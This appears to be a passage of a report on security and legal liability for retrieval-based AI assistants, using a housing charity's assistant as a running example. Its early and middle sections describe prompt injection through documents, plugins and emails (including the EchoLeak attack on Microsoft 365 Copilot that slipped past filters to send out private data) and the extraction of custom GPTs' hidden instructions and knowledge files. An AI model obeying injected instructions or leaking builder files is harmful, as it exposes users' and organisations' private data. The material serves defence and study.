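The researchers also counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. If the tries were independent and every GPT equally vulnerable, the three averages would mean per-try success rates of about 16%, 57% and 64%, which would still leave a large gap between chat and documents.

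A more skilled attacker in the chat can close much of that gap. The researchers tried 12 disguised versions of the requests on the GPTs that had resisted the basic ones. Some well-known tricks never worked, but the best method succeeded in 75.8% of these cases. Adding those successes to the basic ones gives about 86% overall, close to the rates for documents. In these attacks the user is the attacker, whereas a malicious document can harm a user who has done nothing wrong.

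Wu and colleagues found that a user's uploads went into the same folder as the builder's files, and they treated both as the GPT's knowledge. They could not edit other people's GPTs, so they presumably added their files as users. For the charity, their knowledge-file result is therefore more relevant to a tenant who uploads a landlord's letter than to an outsider who tries to replace a leaflet.

In separate tests, 80.2% of the popular GPTs revealed their instructions in response to a simple request, and every attempt to get details of tools and knowledge files succeeded. The researchers then rebuilt some of the GPTs with extra instructions to protect this information and to ignore orders in files. After that, 14% to 19% of attempts to misuse tools through outside content succeeded, as did 0% to 12.5% of attempts through knowledge files. However, the researchers repeated the same attacks instead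 of designing new ones to get around the extra instructions, and they did not measure whether those instructions made the GPTs less useful.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private information. Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's messages and files. According to Reddy and Gujral, the attacker needed no account at the victim's organisation, and the employee did not have to click on anything.

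The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its retriever could select the email along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the instructions and put sensitive information into its reply in a form that made the employee's software send it to the attacker automatically. The attack bypassed a filter for prompt injection and two safeguards on what a reply could send out.

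Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. EchoLeak shows that this kind of attack could work on a widely used product, though Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw outside research.

The model could not have caused this leak without the deployed system, which let strangers add text to the input, gave the model access to private files, and provided a way to send information out. Builders can check other products for the same combination. The charity's assistant, for example, reads web pages, has staff phone numbers in its files, and can send details to a calendar service.

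### Current models

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol, one of its newest models, withstood 99.99% of direct injection attacks and 97.13% of those arriving through outside content in the company's own tests (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The second figure matters more for a system that reads documents. It means 2.87% of those attacks succeeded, nearly 300 times the 0.01% rate for direct attacks.

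A low failure rate per attempt gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 24 of them would have about an even chance of producing at least one success:

1 − 0.9713²⁴ ≈ 50%

The true figure could be lower, because real attempts often resemble one another and a model that resists one may resist the rest. It could also be higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

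Results also depend on how difficult the test is. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* reported that the company's latest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests, which had become too easy to show further improvement. OpenAI therefore trained a model to search for new attacks. The security company PromptArmor, which has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, built harder tests around long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider tested.

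### Malicious plugins and skills

A malicious plugin or skill could be harder to resist than a malicious document, because the attacker becomes one of the system's builders and can write part of its instructions (i) as well as its reference files (D). A model should ignore an order in a web page, but it has to follow a skill's instructions for the skill to work.

PromptArmor's tests include skills as an entry point, but little public evidence shows how many skills are malicious or how often their attacks succeed. Researchers found password-collecting actions in OpenAI's GPT store, so a provider's review can miss harmful additions, though plugins and skills may now go through different checks.

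A letting agent's plugin, installed alongside the charity's, could contain instructions to discourage tenants from disputing deductions. The tenant might then drop a valid claim, even though the charity's leaflets were accurate and its own tests still passed. To find this problem, the charity would have to test its plugin alongside others that tenants are likely to install.

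## How private files and instructions leak

Some people want to take information out of a system rather than plant it there. The charity's assistant could leak two kinds of private information. The underlying model may have memorised personal details from its training data, such as a phone number on an old web page. The assistant also has the instructions and files the caseworker added, including the staff handbook, which lists direct phone numbers. In an ordinary chat with the same model, only the memorised details could leak.

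### Secrets from training and secrets from the builder

Memorised text is stored across the model's weights, so the charity can't delete it or hide it from particular users. A retrieved passage is easier to copy because it appears word for word in the model's input, but the charity can remove the file or control who can retrieve it.

In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how retrieval affects both kinds of leak. They built one document store from 500,000 emails of the energy company Enron and another from 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors. They sent 250 requests designed to make a model repeat whatever it had retrieved. With either store, GPT-3.5 copied out stored text in response to 46% of the requests. When the requests asked about particular diseases, the rate for the medical conversations rose to 73%.

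To study training data, the researchers switched to GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small model whose public training data includes the Enron emails. The table shows how many email addresses and phone numbers they extracted with 5,000 requests.

| Text added to each request | Email addresses from training | Phone numbers from training | Phone numbers from the document store |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 27 | – |
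| Random characters | 62 | 17 | – |
| An instruction to protect privacy | 252 | 7 | – |
| Retrieved medical conversations | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Retrieved Wikipedia text | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Retrieved emails from another collection | 4 | 17 | 65 |

With retrieval, the model revealed hardly any of the email addresses it had memorised. Adding random characters also reduced these leaks, so part of the effect came from disrupting the request. In a second test, the model had to continue passages from its training data. Random characters made almost no difference there, but retrieval cut reconstructions from 213 in 1,000 to between 33 and 70. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model relies less on its memory when it has other text to draw on.

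The last row shows the limit of this protection. When the document store was another collection of emails, the total number of leaked phone numbers tripled from 27 to 82, because most now came from the store. The protection also applies only to the deployed system, and anyone who wants the training data can usually query the same underlying model without the documents. GPT-Neo is a small raw pretrained model, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a current chat model would reveal.

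Later research has found more places where a RAG system can leak. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers, identified five: the stored documents, the vectors made from them, the retrieved passages, the answers and the users' own messages. An attacker may be able to reconstruct text from the vectors, even though they look like meaningless numbers. Users' messages can leak if the system saves them for reuse. For example, if a tenant types her new address, the system could reveal it to a later user even though no file contains it.

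*Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (2024) proposes retrieving from artificial documents that imitate the originals. Other remedies add random noise or encrypt the search. Xu and colleagues note that such protections commonly make a system less useful, slower or worse at finding passages. Artificial records might be good enough for general medical advice, but a caseworker who asks when a tenant's hearing is needs the real date.

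*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company should give a fine-tuned model only to people who may read every confidential document used to train it. Under that rule, if three caseworkers at a charity each have case files that the others may not read, and the charity trains one model on all of them, none of the three may use it. With retrieval, they can share one model and each receive passages only from their own files.

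### Files in custom GPTs

Within days of the launch of custom GPTs in November 2023, builders learned that users could download the files they had uploaded. The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023) reported that the salary-data company Levels.fyi had uploaded a spreadsheet so its GPT could draw charts, and users could get the whole spreadsheet by asking for it. OpenAI soon added a warning to the upload screen that files could be downloaded when Code Interpreter, the tool that runs code, was on.

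Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, tested 216 GPTs, allowing three attempts at each. They extracted the instructions from 97.2% and files from all 24 GPTs on which they tried. Some of these GPTs had explicit orders not to share the material. They also found that one of OpenAI's interfaces disclosed the names and sizes of files. They told OpenAI, which stopped direct queries from returning these details before they published. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Concerns About File Information Extraction from GPTs Uploads*, a builder described finding an outside website that listed the names and sizes of their GPT's files.

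Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of these leaks, *When GPT Spills the Tea*. They analysed the store listings of 651,022 GPTs, collected in July 2024, and found that 154,870 (23.79%) had knowledge files. They also recorded the data that OpenAI's servers exchanged with a user's browser during conversations with 1,466 GPTs. They found five ways that the files, or information about them, could leak.

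| Route | What a user could obtain | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Store listing | Number and types of files | The server sent details that the page didn't need |
| Start of a conversation | Titles, types and sizes | The server sent the GPT's setup data to the browser |
| Search of the files | Titles and text | The server sent the retrieved text to the browser |
| Code Interpreter | The original files | Users could get around the download check |
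| The chat itself | Titles and text, sometimes invented | The model disclosed them in its answer |

The first three routes do not depend on what the model writes. A GPT could refuse every question about its files while the server sent the files' text to the user's browser, where anyone who knew how to inspect the traffic could read it. The search route exposed 55.3% of the files in the GPTs tested. It exposed the smallest files first, up to about 100,000 tokens per GPT, so a short staff handbook would be more likely to leak than a long legal manual.

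The fourth route was the most serious. OpenAI had a check that stopped ordinary users from downloading a builder's files, but Code Interpreter could read those files, and users could tell it what to do. The researchers tried this route on 450 randomly chosen GPTs with files. They downloaded original files from 284 of the 296 with Code Interpreter on (95.95%) and from none of the 154 with it off. If the true rate without the tool were 2%, a sample of 154 would show no cases only about 4% of the time, so the true rate is very probably below 2%.

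Turning off Code Interpreter did not make the files private, because their text could still leak through search. This explains how the 2023 test obtained files from GPTs without Code Interpreter. Those GPTs displayed text from the file in the chat instead of supplying the original.

Of the 12 GPTs with Code Interpreter that resisted, six had a technical fault that blocked all downloads. The other six had instructions not to disclose their files, but the researchers could read those instructions and still get the files' text in other ways.

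The leaks also affected people other than the builders. Shen and colleagues reviewed 566 of the PDFs they had obtained and classed 163 (28.80%) as infringing copyright because each carried an explicit notice against copying. These included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly and training materials priced at more than $2,000. A builder may have had permission to use a book despite the notice, but few publishers would permit strangers to download it. The percentage does not measure how many files were confidential, since a charity's case notes, for example, would carry no copyright notice and would count as legitimate.

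The fifth route, the chat, was the least reliable. When GPTs listed their files, their answers were 84.2% accurate with Code Interpreter on and 65.4% with it off. Some GPTs left files out, and others made up names. Studies that count any file name in an answer as a leak may therefore overstate the problem.

Another flaw was in how OpenAI separated GPTs from one another. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a security blog post, found that the GPTs a person used shared one workspace for running code. When a GPT ran code, its knowledge files went into that workspace, where another builder's GPT could read them, and no instruction in the first GPT could have prevented this.

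OpenAI acknowledged Shen and colleagues' report, but the researchers' paper mentions no fix. In late 2025, Wu and colleagues could still get most of the popular GPTs they tested to reveal their instructions. As of 2026, OpenAI's guide for builders suggests handbooks and "internal content" as knowledge files but does not warn that users may extract them. Builders may never learn of a leak, because OpenAI does not let them read users' conversations with their GPTs.

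### Why "do not reveal this" is not access control

Access control decides whether a particular person may have a particular piece of information, whereas an instruction to keep the handbook secret only adds text to the model's input. The model has to weigh that text against the user's request after it has already received the secret.

Shen and colleagues showed how unpredictable secrecy instructions are. They took three that builders had written and tested each one alone and with three different sets of ordinary instructions, for 12 setups in all. Every test file leaked in six setups, none leaked in five, and a quarter leaked in one. One secrecy instruction protected every file when used alone but none when combined with any of the ordinary sets. The most effective one explicitly forbade copying and downloading, and it failed only in the setup where a quarter of the files leaked.

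A charity that tests its secrecy instruction and then edits the assistant's tone would therefore have to test the instruction again. The instruction is still worth having because it deters casual requests. Yu and colleagues had four experts attack GPTs with secrecy instructions. Three of the four failed to extract the instructions from the version without Code Interpreter, but all four obtained the file from both versions within ten attempts.

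Filters that scan answers for sensitive text can't tell whether the reader is entitled to see it, as Bhatt and colleagues point out. For example, a caseworker may be allowed to see a colleague's direct number when a tenant is not, but the text is the same for both. Filters can also miss a secret that the answer paraphrases or disguises.

A language model used to control access can make mistakes. *ARBITER* (2025) uses language models to enforce rules about which roles may see what, and 85% of its decisions were correct in a test with invented roles. The other 15% either exposed restricted information or withheld permitted information. ARBITER is meant to supplement an ordinary list of permissions, which always gives the same result for the same person and file.

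The charity's safest policy is to write the assistant's instructions as if tenants will read them, and to leave the staff handbook out of a public GPT. A leaked instruction to use plain English would embarrass nobody, unlike a leaked password or caseworker's home number.

### Retrieval that checks each user's permissions

A private file can stay in the document store if the system searches only what the current user may read. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing company AI systems, describes this as asking both whether a passage is relevant and whether this user may have it for this purpose. If S is the whole store, the passages open to user u are

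S(u) = {z in S : u may read z}

and the retriever picks the k best passages from S(u) instead of S. The rest of the system stays the same.

Suppose the charity moves its assistant to a system that requires users to sign in and adds the case file of the woman whose former partner is looking for her. The file contains her letters and her caseworker's notes, which include her new address.

| Person signed in | Public leaflets | Her letters | Caseworker's notes |
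|---|---|---|---|
| Her caseworker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The woman herself | Yes | Yes | No |
| Her former partner | Yes | No | No |

When the charity adds the file, the system splits it into passages and attaches these permissions to each one. When the former partner asks where she lives, the system looks up his identity, excludes the case file and ranks only the leaflets. The address never enters the model's input, so no prompt can make the model repeat it from there. The model might still suggest other ways to trace her, so the charity also needs it to refuse harmful requests.

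If the system picked the five best passages before removing the forbidden ones, it might have to discard four from the case file and keep only one from the leaflet. Filtering first leaves all five places for passages the user may read.

Permissions can also change between indexing and answering. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that an identity check before retrieval is not enough, and recommends checking permissions again before the passages reach the model. If the woman's case passes to a new caseworker on Monday, the old one should lose access that day, even if nobody has rebuilt the index. *AGL-1* also calls for a record of each request, the documents and versions involved, and the reason for allowing or denying access. If the woman's address leaked, the charity could use this record to find out who had received the notes.

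Checking only the user's permissions is not enough when someone else will read the answer. If the caseworker asks the assistant to draft a letter to the landlord, the assistant could draw on notes that she is allowed to read but he is not. Bhatt and colleagues propose that the system retrieve only what both are allowed to read, or ask for her explicit consent. This restriction would also have limited EchoLeak, in which an outsider's email made an assistant send out files that the employee using it was allowed to open.

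The stricter option can make the assistant nearly useless. A good letter needs the dates on which the tenant reported the damp, but the landlord may be entitled to read only the public leaflets. Asking the caseworker for consent solves this if she checks what she is approving. Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft are right that a fixed check gives a guarantee that filters can't, but it guarantees only that permissions are enforced as someone has set them.

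A custom GPT's knowledge files have no such check, because everyone who opens the GPT draws on the same files. The successors to custom GPTs offer more control, depending on where the charity puts the information. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* explains that an owner can share a skill with chosen people or groups, but sharing controls who may use the skill, not who may see each supporting file. When a plugin connects to another service, OpenAI limits it to what the connected account may open. Caseworkers who sign in individually therefore reach only their own files, but if an administrator sets up one connection for everybody, the assistant may be able to show any of them whatever the shared account can open.

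### Workplace assistants that find too much

A workplace assistant can reveal files that nobody meant to share, even when it checks permissions correctly. Suppose the charity's manager once saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff, and no one looked there for three years. Then a new colleague asks the assistant how pay rises work, and it answers with everyone's salary. The colleague was always allowed to open the spreadsheet but would never have found it without the assistant.

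This problem, often called oversharing, can happen without an attacker. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 report that customers of Microsoft's Copilot found it could let staff read human resources documents and the chief executive's emails. They also say fear of such leaks remains a significant barrier to companies adopting AI tools. Neither point shows how often oversharing happens.

A plugin makes existing access to data much easier to use, so it can lead to oversharing even though, as OpenAI correctly says, it grants no new access by itself. Before the charity connects its shared drive, it should look for folders open to all staff and start with the few that caseworkers need. It should also search for personal details in ordinary documents. Bodea and colleagues warn that people often include them without realising that a RAG system will later index the file.

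Researchers have paid less attention to leaks to staff than to leaks to outsiders. Bodea and colleagues found that most proposed protections for stored documents remove personal details before users can see them, and that far fewer address staff seeing what they shouldn't. They scored access control at 0.65 out of 1 for relevance but only 0.17 for maturity. The scores reflect how research papers treat each defence, so commercial products may be more mature.

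Whether someone should open a file can depend on why they want it. A caseworker may need to open any case file when covering for a sick colleague, but should not browse a neighbour's file out of curiosity. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes systems that also consider the purpose of a question and the sensitivity of the passage. Judging purpose from a question is uncertain, because a curious caseworker can word it as if it were for work. The charity could use such a judgement to block access that the permission list allows, or to ask the caseworker for a reason, but never to grant access that the list denies, so that a mistake would inconvenience a caseworker without opening a file to anyone new.

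## Who answers for the system's errors

When the charity's assistant gives a tenant the wrong deadline, the tenant sees a single answer from the charity. Several parties may have contributed to that answer, and the one that caused the error may not be the one held liable for it.

### What each party controls and can know

| Party | In the example | Controls | Can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company that trained the model | The weights, the safety training, when the model changes | How the model does on general tests |
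| Platform | The service that hosts the assistant | How the system splits and searches files, and what it records | Which passages the model received |
| Builder | The caseworker | Instructions, choice of files and tools | What the assistant is for and who will use it |
| Organisation offering the service | The charity | Whether to offer the assistant at all | Complaints, and what the errors cost tenants |
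| Owner of the documents | The charity, a legal publisher or the owner of a web page | The text and its corrections | When the text changed, but often not who retrieves it |
| User | The tenant | The question, and what to do with the answer | The facts of the tenancy, but seldom the law |

One party can have several roles. With a custom GPT, OpenAI is both the provider and the platform. What a caseworker does at work usually counts legally as the charity's own conduct. If the charity had hired a consultant to build the assistant, their contract would affect which of them finally pays.

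The party that hears about an error often can't investigate it. A tenant will complain to the charity, which can't read the conversation and may have only the tenant's screenshot. OpenAI has the conversation but no particular reason to know that 28 days is wrong.

### One wrong deadline and its possible causes

Suppose the assistant tells a tenant that she has 28 days to dispute a deduction, when the law allows 14. She objects on day 20 and loses £600. Any of these causes could have produced that wrong answer.

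| Cause | What a full record would show | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The handbook is out of date | The model received the handbook page and repeated it | The charity |
| The retriever missed the new leaflet | Both documents in the store, only the handbook in the input | The platform, or the builder by removing the handbook |
| Splitting cut off the words "for tenancies before the new law" | A passage that ends too early | The platform |
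| The model ignored the leaflet | "14 days" in the input, "28 days" only in the answer | The provider |
| An instruction to answer in one sentence removed a condition | A correct answer once the instruction is gone | The builder |
| A landlord altered a public wiki | A web passage with a recent edit | The landlord, or the builder by turning off web search |
| The tenant named the wrong type of tenancy | A correct answer to the question she typed | The tenant, or the builder by having the assistant check |

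The charity could look for the cause by changing one part of the system at a time and asking the question again. But the answer might be corrected by removing the handbook, by using a retriever that ranks recent pages higher, or by using a model that gives more weight to revision dates. Each of three parties could then have prevented the whole loss, so there is no natural way to divide the £600 between them by cause alone. A court also has to decide what each party owed the tenant.

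### Chatbots on a company's own website

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled should apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that said the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but got no refund.

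The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, the customer had to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that he reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

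The link to the correct page didn't help Air Canada. Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another, or know which part to believe. He awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (The damages seem to be C$10 too low, since the two fares add up to C$1,640.36 and the tribunal used C$1,630.36.)

Air Canada supplied no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision leaves open whether it was a language model, a search tool or a fixed script. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Moffatt* is therefore weak evidence of how courts will treat errors specific to language models, though its reasoning does not depend on the technology.

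The ruling also leaves open what precautions would have been enough, whether Air Canada could recover the money from a supplier, and whether a disclaimer would have protected it. The airline mentioned contract terms but never produced them. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. The tribunal also based the duty of care on a commercial relationship. A tenant who received free advice would need another basis for that duty, such as the charity's invitation to rely on its assistant.

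A higher court in Germany reached a similar result in May 2026. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had an AI chatbot on its website to book appointments and answer questions. According to the law firm MME (2026), the chatbot described the two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, titles they did not hold. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and later published the judgment, which records that Aesthetify called the false titles an oversight. The company shut the chatbot down but refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims.

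The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. It rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares this result to *Moffatt*. The association sought an order rather than compensation, so no customer had to prove a loss. The judgment was not yet final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

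Both cases suggest that the charity, not the model's provider, would be the first to answer to its tenants. Neither settled who should ultimately bear the cost.

### Answers that summarise retrieved pages

Google's AI Overviews are a form of RAG, because a model summarises pages that the search engine finds. Two German courts ruled on them within a week of each other and described them very differently.

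| | Munich, 28 May 2026 | Berlin, 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Overviews linked a publisher to scams | AI summaries listed cheap imitations of branded perfumes |
| Area of law | A company's reputation | Trade marks and unfair competition |
| Whether the retrieved pages made the claim | Not the central one | Yes |
| How the court thought users see the text | As a complete answer | As a summary of other people's pages |
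| Who the court thought shapes the content | Google | Mainly the pages' publishers |
| Result | Order against Google on most points | Claim rejected |

In the Munich case, a search for the publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began with "yes". The overview connected the publisher with other companies, and its first source was a law firm's warning about one of them. The warning did not mention the publisher, and none of the linked pages made the connection. In the terms used earlier, the answer was false and ungrounded, and its citation did not support it.

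LG München I (2026), the regional court that heard the case, held that the overview was Google's own statement because the model had reworded the results, arranged them under its own headings and added claims that none of them contained. The court also reasoned that Google could check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone, but could not check a complaint that a linked page is false in the same way. It added that the publisher could not sue the owners of the linked pages for a claim they had never made, so if Google were not liable either, nobody would be.

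Google argued that users could follow the links and knew they should. The judges replied that being able to check a statement does not normally free anyone from liability for it, and compared users who don't follow the links to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. The comparison fits the earlier finding that readers seldom look at citations.

The court suggested that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but it didn't have to decide this because the publisher had complained. The publisher sent a warning on 2 February, and a search on 10 February still produced a similar text. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary and the court's theory of liability unusual. The order is interim, and Google planned to appeal, according to Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

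The Berlin case concerned people who asked Google for "scent twins" of famous perfumes. LG Berlin II (2026) held that, under trade mark law, Google had not used the brand names in its own commercial communication. The court reasoned that an attentive user would see AI summaries as a new format for search results, and that their content depended on what others had published. The perfume company had also not shown that Google favoured its advertisers' pages.

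The courts' results are easier to reconcile than their reasoning. A company can be responsible for a false statement without using a trade mark, and the Berlin summaries repeated comparisons that appeared on the pages. The Munich court's point about a gap in protection does not apply in the Berlin case, since the perfume company could sue the sellers. But the courts disagree about what users believe and who controls the text. The Berlin court thought users would recognise a summary of others' content even if it named no sources, whereas the Munich court thought they would have no reason to doubt the answer.

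*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, leans toward the Berlin view. It argues that treating every generated answer as the operator's own statement would encourage operators to block too much. It also cites an EU code of practice on AI-generated content, which stresses transparency and risk management and does not treat every output as authored by the provider. That code doesn't settle who is liable for a false statement. LG München I noted that the AI Act's complaint procedure leaves people's other legal remedies intact.

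The charity's responsibility for a false statement may depend on whether the statement came from a document or from the model. If the assistant invents a criminal record for a named landlord, the Munich reasoning applies almost directly. If it accurately summarises a false newspaper report, the charity can argue more strongly that the statement is someone else's. That argument is weaker for the charity's own leaflets, because the charity wrote them and chose them for the assistant.

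### American and Chinese rulings

American courts had not settled who answers for an AI system's errors by late July 2026. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that Google's AI showed searchers a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had cancelled contracts after reading this. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported in January that a federal judge had found only that Google missed the deadline for moving the case from state to federal court.

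In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (July 2026), the Delaware Superior Court let the activist Robby Starbuck's case against Google proceed. Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots attributed invented crimes to him, cited invented sources for them, and continued to do so after repeated complaints. The court decided only that his claims met the state's minimal standard for going forward, which requires that success be possible, not probable. For this motion, Google accepted that an AI output can be defamatory.

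Part of Starbuck's evidence is a chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. A language model's account of its own history is poor evidence, and GPTs' lists of their own files were also often wrong. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that, before any evidence had been exchanged, the judge also declined to dismiss the theory that the AI could review its own programming.

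Section 230, the US law that generally shields online services from liability for content that other people provide, may not protect these companies. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, the participants argue that it doesn't cover AI-generated content. A defendant could answer that a close summary of a retrieved page is still somebody else's content. That defence would be weakest where the model added something that wasn't on the page, as in Munich.

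A Chinese court was more favourable to a provider. A user asked a general chatbot about a university campus that didn't exist. The chatbot kept answering that it did, and its output included a promise of ¥100,000 if the answer proved wrong, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The user sued, but the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim around the turn of 2026, and the judgment is final.

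Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that a Chinese court classed the AI's output as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault and harm. The provider met its duty of care by using common technical measures to improve accuracy and warning users about errors, according to Chang Tsi & Partners' *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that the court worried liability without fault could hinder innovation. A warning about errors is a stronger defense for a general chatbot than for a service that offers housing advice, because that service invites tenants to rely on it for housing questions.

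### The EU's new product liability rules

European product law starts from the opposite position to the Hangzhou court. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect.

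Suppose the charity also helps tenants in Dublin, where EU law applies. The assistant tells a tenant that she can safely relight a faulty boiler, and carbon monoxide injures her. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the tenant who lost £600 over a deadline would have no claim under it, even though a wrong deadline is the error this assistant is most likely to make.

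The boiler case has a difficulty too, because the directive does not count information as a product. In 2021, under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. An Austrian paper had published a tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. A defendant could argue that the assistant's answer is also just advice. The tenant could reply that the newspaper worked as designed, whereas software that turns a correct leaflet into a dangerous instruction has malfunctioned. Her argument is weaker if the leaflet was wrong.

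If the assistant does count as defective, several parties may be liable:

- The manufacturer of the whole product, which can be anyone who puts their own name on it. This could be the charity if it supplies the assistant as a commercial activity. Free services can count, but a charity's free advice may fall outside.
- The manufacturer of a defective component, such as the model, if that component made the product defective.
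- Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it.

A modification is substantial if product safety rules define it that way. Where those rules set no threshold, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must create a new hazard or raise the risk. Adding housing leaflets to a service designed for uploaded files would probably not qualify, because the provider should have foreseen it, but turning the service into a gas-safety inspector might. A person who modifies a product can also avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect.

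The defence that a defect appeared after the sale fails if the defect comes from an update within the manufacturer's control. A provider that replaces the model under a working assistant could therefore be liable for a fault that the new model introduces.

When two parties are liable for the same damage, the injured person may claim the full amount from either, and the two parties then settle their shares between themselves. If the tenant's injury costs her €20,000 and the charity can pay only €5,000, she can recover the rest from the provider if it is also liable. No contract can exclude or limit this liability toward her. Courts can order defendants to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

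Moving from a custom GPT to a plugin may change which rules apply. A GPT launched in 2024 remains under the older rules, and it is disputed how those apply to software. A plugin that the charity first offers in January 2027 may count as a new product, and so fall under the newer rules, even if its instructions and files are the same.

### When a builder becomes a provider under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates conduct and does not provide compensation. It uses "provider" for two roles. The provider of a general-purpose model trains the model or has it trained, and must, for example, document it and adopt a copyright policy. The provider of an AI system develops the system or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its work.

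Adding prompts or documents does not make the charity a model provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if

C(modification) > C(original) / 3

where C is the computing used in training. Writing instructions and uploading files involve no training, so the left side is zero. Even ordinary fine-tuning falls far short. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token. Training a model of 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the original figure is unknown, the guidelines' lowest threshold is a third of 10²³, roughly 8,000 times as much.

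One exception is unrelated to training. The guidelines treat a company as a model's provider if it builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU even though the model's developer has clearly excluded the EU market.

The charity may still be the provider of its assistant as a system. Since 2 August 2026, providers of systems that interact with people have had a duty, light for a housing assistant, to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

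The duties grow if the system is given a high-risk purpose. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating, on a public authority's behalf, whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, but not explaining tenancy law to tenants. If Dublin's council adopted the assistant and added one instruction, to assess which applicants qualify for emergency housing support, the system would have a high-risk purpose even though its weights and leaflets stayed the same.

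Under Article 25 of the Act, whoever changes the purpose in this way takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider. These include managing risks, keeping technical documentation and logs, and designing for human oversight. The original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it clearly ruled out converting its system to a high-risk use. Some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task are exempt, but not if they profile people.

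These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. A council planning such a system has time to prepare, but ordinary liability law already applies to its mistakes.

### Personal data and the laws on frontier models

Data protection law gives the organisation its own duties. Whoever decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a platform that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. If the charity puts case files in the document store, it will normally be the controller for them. Germany's data-protection authorities issued joint guidance on RAG in October 2025. They recognise that retrieval can make answers more accurate. They also ask organisations to assess the processing in each part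 of the system, and warn that adding RAG doesn't fix legal defects in how a provider trained the model.

The division of responsibility matters when someone asks the charity to erase an address. The charity can delete the case file and have the platform delete everything made from it, but only the provider can deal with a copy the model memorised.

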